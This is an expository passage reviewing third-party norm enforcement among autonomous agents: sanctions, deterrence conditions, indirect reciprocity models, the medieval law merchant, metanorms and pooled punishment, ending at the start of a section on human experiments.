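# Third-party norm enforcement among autonomous agents: reputation, exclusion and material penalties

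## What third-party enforcement is and how a sanction deters

In third-party norm enforcement, someone other than the victim punishes those who break a shared rule or rewards those who keep it. Neighbours who gossip about a cheat do this, and so do judges, online marketplaces and, more recently, programs that trade with one another. Economists have worked out much of the theory for courts and police, experimenters have observed it in groups of people, and computer scientists have built it into systems of autonomous agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers of such systems must decide whether a bad reputation is enough to make agents follow the rules, or whether someone must also be able to take something away from them.

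### A trade that goes wrong

Suppose a buying agent pays a selling agent for a data set, and the seller keeps the payment and sends nothing. Cheating leaves the seller four units better off than delivering would have. The buyer can complain, ask for its money back and never deal with that seller again. An onlooker can warn others, or spend some of its own money to make the seller worse off. An agent that meets the seller later can look up the seller's record and refuse to trade. The market platform can fine the seller, suspend its account, or keep a deposit the seller paid on joining.

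Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a simulated market with nearly the same options. Eighteen language-model agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions over several steps) barter three goods. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Any agent can broadcast a warning. Depending on the experimental condition, agents can also cut the trading link to a cheat, pay to sanction it, or file a complaint.

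The seller in the example broke a *norm*, a shared rule of conduct whose violation others treat as grounds for a sanction. In *Social norms and human cooperation*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) define a social norm as a standard of behaviour based on widely shared beliefs about how group members ought to act in a given situation. Beliefs are harder to attribute to programs, so it is easier to look at how agents respond to a breach.

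A *sanction* is a consequence that someone attaches to conduct because it breaks or keeps a norm. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, include positive reactions to compliance as well as negative reactions to violations, so a bonus for reliable sellers is also a sanction. They distinguish sanctioning from "regimented" enforcement, which makes the violation impossible. For example, a platform regiments a trade if it holds the buyer's payment until the data set arrives, because the seller then can't take the money without delivering.

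A *third party* is a party that responds to a violation but neither committed it nor was its victim. The onlooker, the later partner and the platform all qualify, but the buyer does not. *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), an experimental paper also by Fehr and Fischbacher, uses a narrower definition that includes only parties whose payoff the violation does not affect. That definition suits a laboratory, because self-interest cannot easily explain why such a person would pay to punish. Few parties in a real market would meet it. For example, a rival seller gains when the platform suspends a cheat, and the platform may depend on fees for its income. An *arbiter* is a third party with a recognised role in judging violations, such as a judge, a platform or a rule-based program.

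The remaining terms describe how a sanction affects the violator. A *material penalty* directly reduces the violator's payoff, for example through a fine, deducted points or a forfeited deposit. *Reputational loss* occurs when others come to believe or record worse things about an agent. *Exclusion*, or ostracism, occurs when individual partners refuse to interact with an agent in the future or an institution shuts it out altogether.

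A worse reputation harms an agent only if others act on it. In one condition of Ng and Shen's market, every agent starts with a public score of 1.0, and each trade moves the score a tenth of the way towards 1 after a completed trade or towards 0 after a theft. One theft therefore lowers a perfect score to 0.9, but the thief keeps the goods and loses out only if a later partner reads the score and trades less with it, or on worse terms. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) describes an earlier design in which separate "controller agents" watch for violations and apply reputational sanctions, ordinary agents avoid anyone with a low reputation, and the bad agents eventually end up outside the system.

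A fine takes effect at once and doesn't depend on what later partners do, but someone must be able to identify the seller, establish what it did and collect the money. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of police, courts and regulators, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out that collection has its own costs and that people hide assets to avoid it.

The market rules in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) include both reputational and material sanctions. Under one set of rules, buyers rate each transaction up or down, and the only thing a simulated seller learns about the stakes is that a higher rating "may attract more buyers". Under the other, a seller can also attach a warranty to its advertisement. If the advertisement is false and a buyer challenges it, the seller loses a stated number of points, and that penalty overrides its income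 from the sale. The seller knows much more precisely what it could lose under the warranty rules, but both sanctions depend on buyers acting.

### Three games

Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from three simple games, or from elaborations of them.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player has 10 points to keep or send to the other, and the experimenter triples any points sent. If both send, each ends with 30 points. If both keep, each ends with 10. If only one sends, the keeper ends with 40 and the sender with nothing. Keeping earns a player 10 points more whatever the other does, so two players who follow their own interest both keep, and each ends with 20 points fewer than if both had sent. The failed data sale has much the same structure, except that the buyer had to move first.

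In the *donation game*, one agent decides whether to pay a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. With c = 10 and b = 30, when each agent makes this decision about the other, the result is the prisoner's dilemma above. A single donation is worth studying by itself because the recipient may never be able to repay it. Any return for generosity must then come from third parties, an arrangement called indirect reciprocity.

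The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much to contribute to a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by a number greater than 1 but smaller than n and divides the proceeds equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In Fehr and Fischbacher's example the endowment is 20 and the multiplier 2, so everyone earns 20 if nobody contributes and 40 if everybody contributes everything. In a group of four, each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor, and a lone free-rider earns 50 while the three full contributors earn 30 each. With two players and an all-or-nothing choice, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

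### Who pays for enforcement

Punishing a cheat burdens the punisher. Fehr and Fischbacher list the risk of retaliation, emotional tension, the loss of a relationship, and the time and money spent. Ng and Shen see the same problem for victims in their market, because a public warning helps everyone else while the agent that gives it risks retaliation.

Suppose eighteen honest agents share a market with one cheat. Whoever punishes the cheat loses 1 unit, but the punishment spares each honest agent, including the punisher, a loss of 0.5. Together the honest agents avoid losing 9 units, but the punisher ends up 0.5 units worse off while each of the others ends up 0.5 units better off, so each agent does best if another one punishes. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. The first-order problem is getting agents to keep the norm. Enforcing the norm is also a public good, so agents are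 tempted to leave it to others. The second-order problem is most acute for *peer sanctioning*, where ordinary members of a group use their own resources to punish or reward others.

One answer is to pay the enforcers. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a simulation of a wireless network in which a telecommunications company paid "enforcement agents" to look for violations. Enforcement still cost money, but the company paid for it. Polinsky and Shavell add that a reward open to everyone can draw too much effort into finding violators, just as an open fishery draws too many boats.

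Another answer is to sanction enforcers who fail to enforce. Yan and colleagues give a small example in a programming language for norms. A program called alice has three seconds to complete a task, misses the deadline and incurs a fine. A second program, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine. If bob fails, the rules require its removal from the system, but an agent still has to carry out that removal.

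Refusing to deal suffers less from the problem than fining does. A later partner who turns the seller away is protecting itself from the next theft, so it doesn't need to act for the public good. The problem is greater for whoever has to warn others, because a warning mostly benefits other agents. Refusing also means giving up a better deal if the cheat offers better terms than anyone else.

The incentive to enforce can also be too strong. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) study language-model agents that compete for a limited total reward, where an agent can gain more from eliminating a rival than it loses by reporting it. This solves the free-riding problem, but it also gives agents a reason to file a *false report*, an accusation against an agent that did not break the norm.

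### When a sanction deters

*Deterrence* is the prevention of a violation by the expectation of a sanction. The standard model goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, which treats offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell reduce this to one inequality for an agent that cares only about averages. If a violation brings a gain g, third parties detect it with probability p, and detection leads to a fine F, the violation pays when g is greater than pF. The fine deters when

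pF ≥ g.

Suppose the data seller gains g = 4 from a violation and the chance of detection is p = 0.5. The fine must be at least 8, twice the gain, because the seller goes undetected half the time.

Exclusion works through lost future dealings, and so its size depends on how much the future counts. Write v for what the seller earns each round from honest trade, over and above what it could earn if shut out. Write δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, for the weight that the seller gives to a payoff one round away. It can also stand for the chance that there is another round at all. Losing the next round's trade costs δv, losing the one after costs δ²v, and the whole series adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Exclusion therefore deters when

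p × δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

With g = 4 and p = 0.5 as before, and v = 1, the lost dealings are worth 9 units at δ = 0.9. The expected loss is 4.5, which is more than g, so the seller delivers. At δ = 0.8 the lost dealings are worth only 4 and the expected loss is 2, so the seller cheats. The break-even point is δ = 8/9, or about 0.89. A modest drop in patience, or in how long the seller expects to stay in business, can therefore more than halve the expected loss. At δ = 0.8, exclusion would only just deter even if detection were certain.

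The 8-unit fine deters cheating at both values of δ, provided the platform can collect it promptly and the seller has at least 8 units. If the seller has only 6, the expected loss is at most 3 and cheating is profitable again. Polinsky and Shavell derive this shortfall for any violator whose wealth is less than the fine needed.

Fines are also easier to increase than exclusion when detection is poor. At p = 0.4, an arbiter can compensate by raising the fine from 8 to 10. Exclusion can take away at most the value of the seller's whole future in the market, which is 9 units at δ = 0.9. At p = 0.4 that gives an expected loss of 3.6, which is too little to deter the seller. Fines are limited too, by what the agent owns now, and which limit is reached first will vary by agent.

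The exclusion formula also assumes that every partner refuses to trade with the seller forever. If one partner in five ignores the seller's record, the seller keeps a fifth of its trade, and at δ = 0.9 the expected loss falls from 4.5 to 3.6, which is too small to deter. Reputational loss always has this weakness when no institution enforces the exclusion. Exclusion does not have to be permanent, however. If every partner refuses, a suspension of 21 rounds is enough at δ = 0.9, because later rounds are discounted so heavily. In an experiment of fixed length, the threat shrinks as the end approaches. Ye and Steinhardt's main simulations last 15 rounds, and a removed agent loses all later rewards. An agent removed after round 5 therefore loses ten rounds of rewards, while one removed after round 14 loses only one.

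Mistakes weaken both kinds of sanction. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, violators face an expected fine of $1,000, but innocent people face one of $200 because officials may frame them. Breaking the law therefore adds only $800 to a person's expected fine. In the data market, if an honest seller runs a 10% risk of being punished by mistake, the fine has to rise from 8 to 10 to deter dishonesty as much as before, and exclusion at δ = 0.9 no longer deters it.

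All of these inequalities depend on the agent's expectations, which may be inaccurate. Polinsky and Shavell stress that people act on perceived probabilities and may take a long time to notice a change in enforcement. This is probably a bigger problem for programs. An agent that learns by trial and error has no estimate of p until it has experienced some sanctions, and a language-model agent may have little information beyond its prompt and training. Either kind of agent may also act without working through the inequalities.

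### Deterrence, incapacitation and signalling

A suspended seller cannot cheat anyone on that platform, whatever it expected beforehand. Economists call this *incapacitation*, and Polinsky and Shavell's examples include drivers who lose their licences and businesses that lose the right to operate. At δ = 0.8 the threat of suspension does not prevent the data seller's first theft, but suspension after that theft prevents the second. A lower chance of detection generally calls for a heavier sanction when the aim is deterrence, but it does not affect how long a sanction should last when the aim is incapacitation. An incapacitating sanction should continue for as long as the harm the violator would do exceeds the cost of keeping it out.

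In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, removal threatens an agent's future rewards and also takes the agent out of play. They judge an enforcement mechanism by how often it removes compliant and non-compliant agents over time. That is a sensible measure of whether the mechanism removes the right agents, but it cannot show whether the threat of removal changed any agent's conduct. A fall in total violations, or in the violation rate among the remaining agents, would not show this either, because removing the worse-behaved agents can lower both without changing how the others behave. A cleaner test compares agents that know of the sanction with similar agents that do not, before any agent has been sanctioned. Deterrence is easier to study with fines, because a fined agent usually stays in the market and can offend again.

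A sanction can also change behaviour by showing others what the rule is. This is called *norm signalling*. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), a study of learning programs, describes a normative order as a shared classification of every action as punishable or not, together with a scheme for penalising the punishable ones. In its account, third-party punishment can be as mild as disapproval or criticism, which may barely harm the target but still show onlookers how the group classifies the act. A new seller that sees the platform suspend another for delivering two days late learns that lateness is a violation, and may then deliver on time even if the penalty would hardly have hurt it. Polinsky and Shavell similarly suggest that enforcing laws against racial discrimination may change people's beliefs about proper conduct and make bystanders readier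 to object, though they suspect the effect is limited if people acquire most of their norms in childhood.

How much a sanction can signal depends on what the agents already know. Ye and Steinhardt write the norms into every agent's prompt, so agents have less to learn from a sanction. Ng and Shen's prompts state that an agent has no obligation to cooperate and should maximise its own utility. In that market, a warning or a fine might be an agent's first sign that others object to theft, or the agent might treat the fine as a price and pay it whenever the goods are worth more than the fine. An experimenter can separate these effects by announcing the rule to some agents without a sanction and measuring how much of the improvement still appears.

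## Formal models of reputation, exclusion and private judges

The deterrence condition compares an agent's gain from a violation with its expected loss, and assumes that someone will impose the loss. Game theorists have tried to work out when other agents would have their own reason to impose it. Their models are proofs and small simulations about idealised agents. These can show that an arrangement would remain stable under stated conditions, and often which part would fail first, but not how many real agents meet those conditions.

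### Helping those who help

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents the best-known model of indirect reciprocity. Agents meet in random pairs, almost never with the same partner twice, and play the donation game, in which the donor can help by losing c so that the recipient gains b. Each agent has an *image score*, which starts at zero, goes up by one when it helps and goes down by one when it refuses. An agent with strategy k helps any recipient whose score is at least k. An agent with k = 0 therefore helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as it has refused.

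In one simulation, 100 agents with randomly chosen strategies had 125 meetings per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations every agent used k = 0. Cooperation depended on agents acting on the recipient's score. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated agents that considered only their own scores, less than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

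They also solved a simpler version with algebra. Here the record shows only an agent's last action as a donor, which is good if it helped and bad if it refused. A *discriminator* knows a given recipient's record with probability q, and helps unless it knows the record to be bad. A defector never helps. An agent that refuses to help a discriminator saves c, but the next time it is a recipient it loses b with probability q. Helping can therefore persist only if qb > c, or

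q > c/b.

With c = 10 and b = 30, agents must know more than a third of the records. They must also interact for enough rounds, because a defector starts with a clean record and benefits from it until others learn of its first refusal. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 2 if agents know every record, 5 if they know half and 11 if they know 40%. There must also be enough discriminators at the start. If agents know every record and play an average of ten rounds, the threshold under Nowak and Sigmund's equations is about 41% of the population, and below that defectors win.

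As a group grows, its members know less about one another's past behavior. In a simulation where about ten random onlookers saw each meeting, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over the long run in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. A market with thousands of sellers could hardly rely on onlookers and would need some kind of shared record.

### Why the record must show whom an agent refused

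A flaw of image scoring is that it penalizes agents for refusing to help defectors. Suppose agent A meets B, a known defector, and refuses to help. The refusal goes on A's record, so C refuses to help A, and D then refuses to help C. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that a discriminator lowers its own score when it refuses to help.

A discriminator that cared only about its payoff would stop discriminating. When every record is public, helping any recipient, good or bad, lowers its payoff by 10 and protects a later benefit of 30, because the record doesn't show who received the help. The agent therefore does best to help everyone, and if every agent does so, defectors lose nothing. Something similar happened in the long simulations, where about one offspring in a thousand took up a random strategy. Discriminators displaced the defectors, unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminators,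 defectors came back to exploit the helpers, and the cycle started again. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) recounts later theoretical findings that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

The remedy is *standing*, which the economist Robert Sugden had already proposed in 1986. An agent loses its good standing only by refusing someone who is in good standing. A donor who helps a cheat still gives up 10, but gains no protection by it, because refusing the cheat would have left the donor's standing intact. If A refuses B because B is a cheat, C, who knows the reason, goes on helping A.

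Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched systematically through rules that rate a donor by its action, its own previous standing and the recipient's standing. The eight most successful rules are known as the *leading eight*. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) states that when all information is public, a population that uses one of these rules cooperates fully and resists invasion by other rules. All eight rate a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one, and all let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing its good standing. They differ in how they rate a good donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that helps or refuses one. Each of these three cases can count as good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

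The leading eight tolerate mistakes fairly well if the record is public. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out which rules remain stable when agents or their judges make errors. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, take from that analysis the condition for two of the eight:

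b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μᵢ)(1 − ε)].

Here μ is the chance that an agent receives the wrong mark, μᵢ the chance that intended help fails, and ε the chance that a refusal looks like help. If each is 5%, the benefit must exceed the cost by about 23%, whereas without errors any excess would be enough.

### Private opinions

All this depends on agents sharing one record. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) likens Ohtsuki and Iwasa's assumption to a central authority that records everyone's behaviour and assigns each agent a reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues studied agents that form their own opinions from imperfect observations. Most of the leading eight strategies became unstable when agents sometimes misperceived others' actions. Even when one of the eight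 evolved, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common.

A refusal seems justified only to observers who agree that the recipient was bad. Suppose A mistakes B's help for a refusal and privately marks B as bad. A then refuses B and considers itself justified. C still thinks well of B, so it marks A as bad for refusing a good agent. When C refuses A, D still thinks well of A and marks C as bad. After one misperception, three agents have each been marked as bad by another agent, though all three followed the rule as they understood the facts. Image scoring doesn't spread disagreement like this, because an observer needs no opinion of the recipient to score the donor, but it brings back the problem of punishing agents who refuse cheats.

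Cooperation is harder to sustain when fewer agents observe each action. Kim and Murase cite a result showing that when observers are so few that agents' opinions become independent, no rule used by the whole population can keep cooperation evolutionarily stable. For a market of autonomous agents, a shared record with some mistakes is probably safer than separate records kept by each agent.

### Gaps in the record, and adding punishment

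In their own analysis, Kim and Murase assume a public record and compare two ways in which information can go missing. In one, some actions go unobserved and leave the donor's reputation unchanged. This does not affect when cooperation is stable, because two effects cancel. If observers see only one action in four, a refusal is a quarter as likely to damage an agent's record, but a bad mark lasts four times as long, because the agent can only remove it by doing something good while observed.

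In the deterrence condition, by contrast, a lower chance of detection always reduces the expected loss, because permanent exclusion can't get any longer to compensate. Kim and Murase add that the cancellation holds only if agents stay much longer than reputations take to change. An agent that expects to leave before anyone sees it behave well has less reason to repair its record.

In the other case, which they call *reputation fading*, a partner's record is sometimes unavailable. Nothing compensates for this, and cooperation is stable only if qb > c, where q is now the chance that the record can be read. This is the same threshold Nowak and Sigmund found.

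Punishment can lower the share of records that agents need to know for cooperation to be stable. Kim and Murase let a donor give up an amount e to take H from the recipient, as an alternative to helping or refusing. The rule that works is to help good and unknown recipients and punish only those known to be bad. A bad agent then loses H as well as missing out on b, the benefit of being helped. Cooperation is therefore stable when q(b + H) exceeds both c and e, where q is the share of records known and c is what a donor gives up to help. With b = 30 and c = 10 as before, if a donor can give up 5 to take away 40, agents need to know only one record in seven, compared with one in three for refusal alone.

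A donor spends the 5 to protect its own reputation. Under these rules, if it merely refuses to help a known cheat, it gets a bad mark and loses more than 5 on average as a result. This solves the second-order free-rider problem, at least as long as the record also shows who failed to punish. Because everyone ends up helping, agents rarely have to punish.

Whether punishment is worthwhile depends on the kind of mistake that agents or observers make. If the record sometimes gives helpful agents a bad mark, or if help often fails by accident, agents punish each other so often that they can end up worse off than if nobody helped anyone. In a 2009 analysis with errors of this sort, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Martin Nowak found that punishment was efficient only in a narrow range. If observers instead sometimes mistake a refusal for help, punishment makes up for the cheats they miss without hitting many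 innocent agents. Adding fines therefore makes sense in a reputation system that tends to overlook violations, but is risky in one that tends to accuse the innocent. Kim and Murase did not test adding punishment when opinions are private, where mistaken bad marks would be common.

### Enforcement without any record

The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that strangers can sometimes sustain cooperation without records. Each agent cooperates until someone cheats it, and from then on it cheats everyone. In a market of eighteen agents that meet in pairs, one cheat can become two after the first round, then four, eight and sixteen, and all eighteen could be cheating after the fifth. This gives a patient agent that depends on the market a reason not to cheat first. But honest agents suffer along with the cheat, and a single accident can set off the same collapse. Milgrom, North and Weingast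 (1990) report in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that Kandori considered such a system "brittle" in an earlier thesis.

Kandori also proved a more practical result, that if each agent carries a label that changes with its conduct, and partners can read the label, sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation without setting off a general collapse.

### How long exclusion should last

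In *Social Norms for Online Communities*, Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011) study how to design such labels when some reports are wrong. In each period, every agent requests a service from one agent and receives a request from another. Providing the service costs the server c and gives the client b. The client then reports what the server did. A reported violation reduces the server's reputation to 0, and each good report raises it by one step, up to a maximum of L. Newcomers start at L.

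In Zhang and colleagues' standard example, 20% of reports are wrong and 10% of agents leave each period. Suppose that every agent follows the rules and that servers refuse any client below the top level. If one good report is enough to return to the top, 18% of agents are without service at any time. The share rises to 31% if it takes two good reports and 40% if it takes three. Zhang and colleagues don't model permanent exclusion, but as the number of reports needed grows, the share given by their formula approaches 64%. An error rate of 20% is high, but at 2% permanent exclusion would still leave 15% of agents without service, compared with 1.8% if a single good report restores an agent.

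Without errors, long punishments would be harmless because nobody would have to serve one. With errors, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the community should provide just enough incentive to prevent violations. It can do this by shortening the punishment, applying it only some of the time, or changing who has to refuse whom. They fully solve the last option for two levels, marked and unmarked. The table uses their standard example, in which agents value a payoff one period away at 80% of the same payoff now, before accounting for the chance of leaving.

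| Who refuses a marked client | Highest cost of service, as a share of the benefit, at which agents comply | Share of possible welfare achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Only servers who are themselves marked | 7% | 97% |
| Only unmarked servers | 38% | 85% |
| All servers | 43% | 82% |

The mildest rule wastes the least, but it works only when the cost of providing the service is low. When that cost is above 43%, no rule in this two-level system produces any cooperation. In an example with four levels, the best punishment length rises from one step to two and then three as the cost increases.

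Longer punishment lowers welfare when the rule about whom to serve stays the same. If the designer can choose a new rule for each length, longer punishment can raise or lower welfare, because a stronger threat may allow agents to serve more of the clients with poor records. Zhang and colleagues also consider agents that rejoin under a new name. This possibility limits how well a community can treat newcomers.

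### The law merchant

Milgrom and colleagues asked how a court without police could make traders pay. Merchants in medieval Europe developed their own commercial law, the law merchant, and took disputes to private judges. A merchant who lost a case could leave town for good, and the judge had little power to seize goods far away.

In their model, two honest traders each earn 1. A trader that cheats an honest partner earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, both earn nothing, as if they hadn't traded. Traders meet as if they stood in two endless lines moving in opposite directions, so no pair meets twice and nothing a trader does can affect its later partners, even indirectly. Kandori's chain of retaliation therefore can't start, and without an institution every trader cheats every time.

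Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, and each meeting goes through six steps.

1. Each trader can pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader that has paid for a query can appeal to the judge, at a further cost C.
4. If an honest trader was cheated, the judge awards it damages J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs it f(J), which can be more than J because transferring assets is expensive.
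6. The judge records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Traders are supposed to query, deal honestly if both have queried and have clean records, appeal if cheated, and pay any judgment against them. No one deals honestly again with a trader who has an unpaid judgment. Working backwards is the easiest way to check whether any trader would gain by departing from these rules.

A trader that refuses to pay a judgment gives up all future honest trade. Each round is worth 1 − Q after the query fee, so the whole future is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight on a payoff one round away. The trader pays if f(J) is no larger than this. A victim appeals if J at least covers C. A trader stays honest if f(J) is at least a − 1, the extra profit from cheating. And traders pay for queries because anyone who skips the query can't appeal, and so invites its partner to cheat. Put together, honest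 trade holds if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of a − 1 and f(C).

Suppose a data seller earns 1 from an honest sale and 5 from a theft, so it gains 4 by cheating, and a query costs 0.1. At δ = 0.9, the seller's future in the market is worth 8.1, and any fine that costs it between 4 and 8.1 will keep it honest, provided the victim gets enough to make an appeal worthwhile. At δ = 0.8, that future is worth only 3.6, so the seller won't pay a fine of 4 or more even if the judge orders it.

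The fine can't exceed what the seller would lose through exclusion, because nobody collects it by force and the seller pays only to keep its record clean. The fine is a material penalty, but it is enforced only through reputation, so it can't deter a seller that certain and permanent exclusion would not deter. A platform that holds a deposit has a stronger penalty, because it can take the 4 units regardless of how much the seller values future trade.

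The fine is still useful because it gives victims a reason to report, and without their reports the judge would have nothing to record. It also lets a cheat make amends and go on trading. That may matter even more for honest traders if the judge sometimes errs, since paying one undeserved fine is much better than permanent exclusion. This is an inference, because Milgrom and colleagues assume a judge that never errs, but the figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit could be large.

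The conditions can hold even when cheating is very profitable and enforcement is expensive. In Milgrom and colleagues' harshest example, an honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, a query costs a third, an appeal costs 3, and half of any settlement payment is lost. At δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 6, which equals the extra profit from cheating. The cheat has to give up 6, of which 3 reaches the victim and exactly covers the appeal. (The article lists the judgment as 6, which fits its own condition only if that means the cost to the payer.) These amounts only just balance, so slightly worse terms would break the system.

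If everyone follows the rules, nobody appeals or pays damages, and the only running cost is Q. The judge also saves a trader from having to track down its partner's previous partners, since the trader only needs to know whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues argue that any system built on refusing to deal with cheats has to spend something on information. A state that can seize property might avoid that expense, and they suggest that this saving is why state courts eventually took over.

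None of this guarantees that honest trade will start. If traders expect everyone to cheat, they have no reason to pay the judge for a query.

Milgrom and colleagues drew partly on the Champagne fairs, which dominated European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, but the history is in dispute. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private arrangements among merchants, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled entry and jailed merchants caught cheating. The dispute doesn't affect the model's mathematics, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that a court can enforce contracts through reputation alone.

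### A judge who takes bribes

A judge who controls everyone's record can abuse that power. Milgrom and colleagues consider one form of extortion in detail. The judge threatens to report a nonexistent unpaid judgment against a trader with a clean record unless the trader pays a bribe, and the trader has no way to warn others.

The threat can fail if traders expect that one bribe leads to another. A trader that pays now expects the judge to demand everything it could earn in every later round, so honest trade has no further value for it. It might as well cheat its next partner and ignore the judgment. A trader that refuses the bribe sits out one round and then goes back to normal. Refusing is better, even if the bribe is tiny, as long as

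a ≤ Q + (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The judge loses a fee whenever a trader sits out, so it only loses money by demanding bribes that nobody pays. For the data seller at δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 8.2, which is more than the 5 the seller earns from theft.

This condition is stricter than the one for honest trade, by exactly the value of the round that the trader sits out. The harshest example above fails it, since cheating there earns 7 and the limit is about 6.3. A market can therefore be profitable enough to work when the judge is honest but not enough to prevent this kind of extortion.

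Milgrom and colleagues expect more trouble from a trader that actually has an unpaid judgment and bribes the judge to hide it. The trader can then cheat an unsuspecting partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Both gain from the bribe, and Milgrom and colleagues offer no solution. A platform that earns commission from a large seller with a bad record has a similar incentive to hide that record, even if nobody offers it a bribe.

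### Metanorms and pooled punishment

The query fee is one way to support enforcement. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had suggested a more direct one, a *metanorm* under which agents punish those who see a violation and let it pass. He simulated groups of twenty agents, each with its own boldness (how readily it cheated) and vengefulness (how readily it punished). When an agent cheated, it gained 3 and every other agent lost 1. If it was punished, it lost 9 and the punisher lost 2. Because vengeful agents reduced their own payoffs by punishing, vengefulness tended to decline, and cheating then became common. When agents could also punish bystanders who had failed to punish, the norm held in all of his runs.

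One objection to punishing bystanders who fail to punish cheats is that someone must then punish those who spare the bystanders, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this by assuming that a single trait governed how an agent treated both cheats and passive bystanders, so no agent could punish the cheats and leave the bystanders to others. If agents can treat the two differently, the free-rider problem returns, because each agent can leave the punishment of bystanders to others.

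Milgrom and colleagues avoid the regress with a single rule that covers every level, in a version of their model where everyone knows how their partner behaved in that partner's previous trade. An agent that breaks the rule, whether by cheating or by failing to punish a cheat, must deal honestly in its next trade while its partner cheats it, and then returns to good standing. Punishing is also profitable, because the punisher gets to cheat. If cheating earns 5 and the victim loses 4, the rule works for any δ of at least 0.8. Punishment would be harder to sustain if the punisher lost something by it, though the threat of being punished for not punishing would still help.

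Karl Sigmund and three colleagues compared two ways of organising punishment in a 2010 study of public goods games. With *peer punishment*, agents pay to punish free-riders afterwards. With *pooled punishment*, they pay into a fund beforehand, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. The fund costs the same whether or not anyone breaks the rules, while peer punishment costs nothing when everyone cooperates. But when everyone cooperates, nobody can tell which agents would punish a free-rider, so agents that leave punishment to others can spread unnoticed. An agent that doesn't pay into the fund is easy to spot even when nobody has broken the rules, and the fund can be used to punish it too. In their model, pooled punishment won out when agents that didn't pay into the fund were also punished. Otherwise, peer punishment did better.

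The law merchant's query fee works much like a contribution to a fund. Every trader pays it in every round, even though nobody cheats, and a trader that doesn't pay finds no honest partner. Unlike a contribution to a fund, the fee also buys protection for the trader that pays it.

### What the models assume

In all these models, payoffs determine how agents act. The traders in the law merchant model choose the option with the highest payoff. Nowak and Sigmund's agents make no choices, but strategies that earn more leave more offspring. Payoffs may not determine how an agent acts if someone has trained or instructed it to do something else. It might keep a norm that it would profit from breaking, or go on cheating although it loses more from exclusion than it gains from cheating.

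The models that rely on records also assume that a record stays attached to the agent that earned it. Otherwise, a trader could leave a judgment unpaid and escape the consequences by returning under another name.

The models of repeated trade also need a future with no known last round. If the traders in the law merchant model knew when the market would close, they would all cheat in the last round, because a cheat would then have no reason to pay a judgment. A clean record would be worthless in that round, so nobody would pay a judgment in the round before to keep one, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. A small chance of closure in every round is much less harmful because it only lowers δ. An agent that might be switched off at any time can therefore have a reason to trade honestly when one that knows its task ends on Friday has none, even if both expect to last equally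 long.

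## Experiments with people

In the models of the law merchant and of indirect reciprocity, agents punish only when they benefit from it. If one stranger cheats another and nobody will meet again, an onlooker with nothing to gain should therefore not spend money to punish the cheater. Many experiments have put people in this position, and a good share pay to punish anyway. Experimenters can add or remove one form of enforcement and measure its cost in points, which is nearly impossible in everyday life. But most subjects are students or online volunteers playing for small sums, and they bring long-held habits into the experiment.

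### Punishment by people with nothing at stake

Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments of 2004 are the usual starting point. The first added an onlooker to the *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The divider had 100 points and could give up to 50 to a partner who had none. The onlooker had 50 points, and each point the onlooker spent on punishment took three from the divider. Sixty-six students in Zurich played once, anonymously and for real money. Onlookers stated in advance how much they would deduct for each possible gift.

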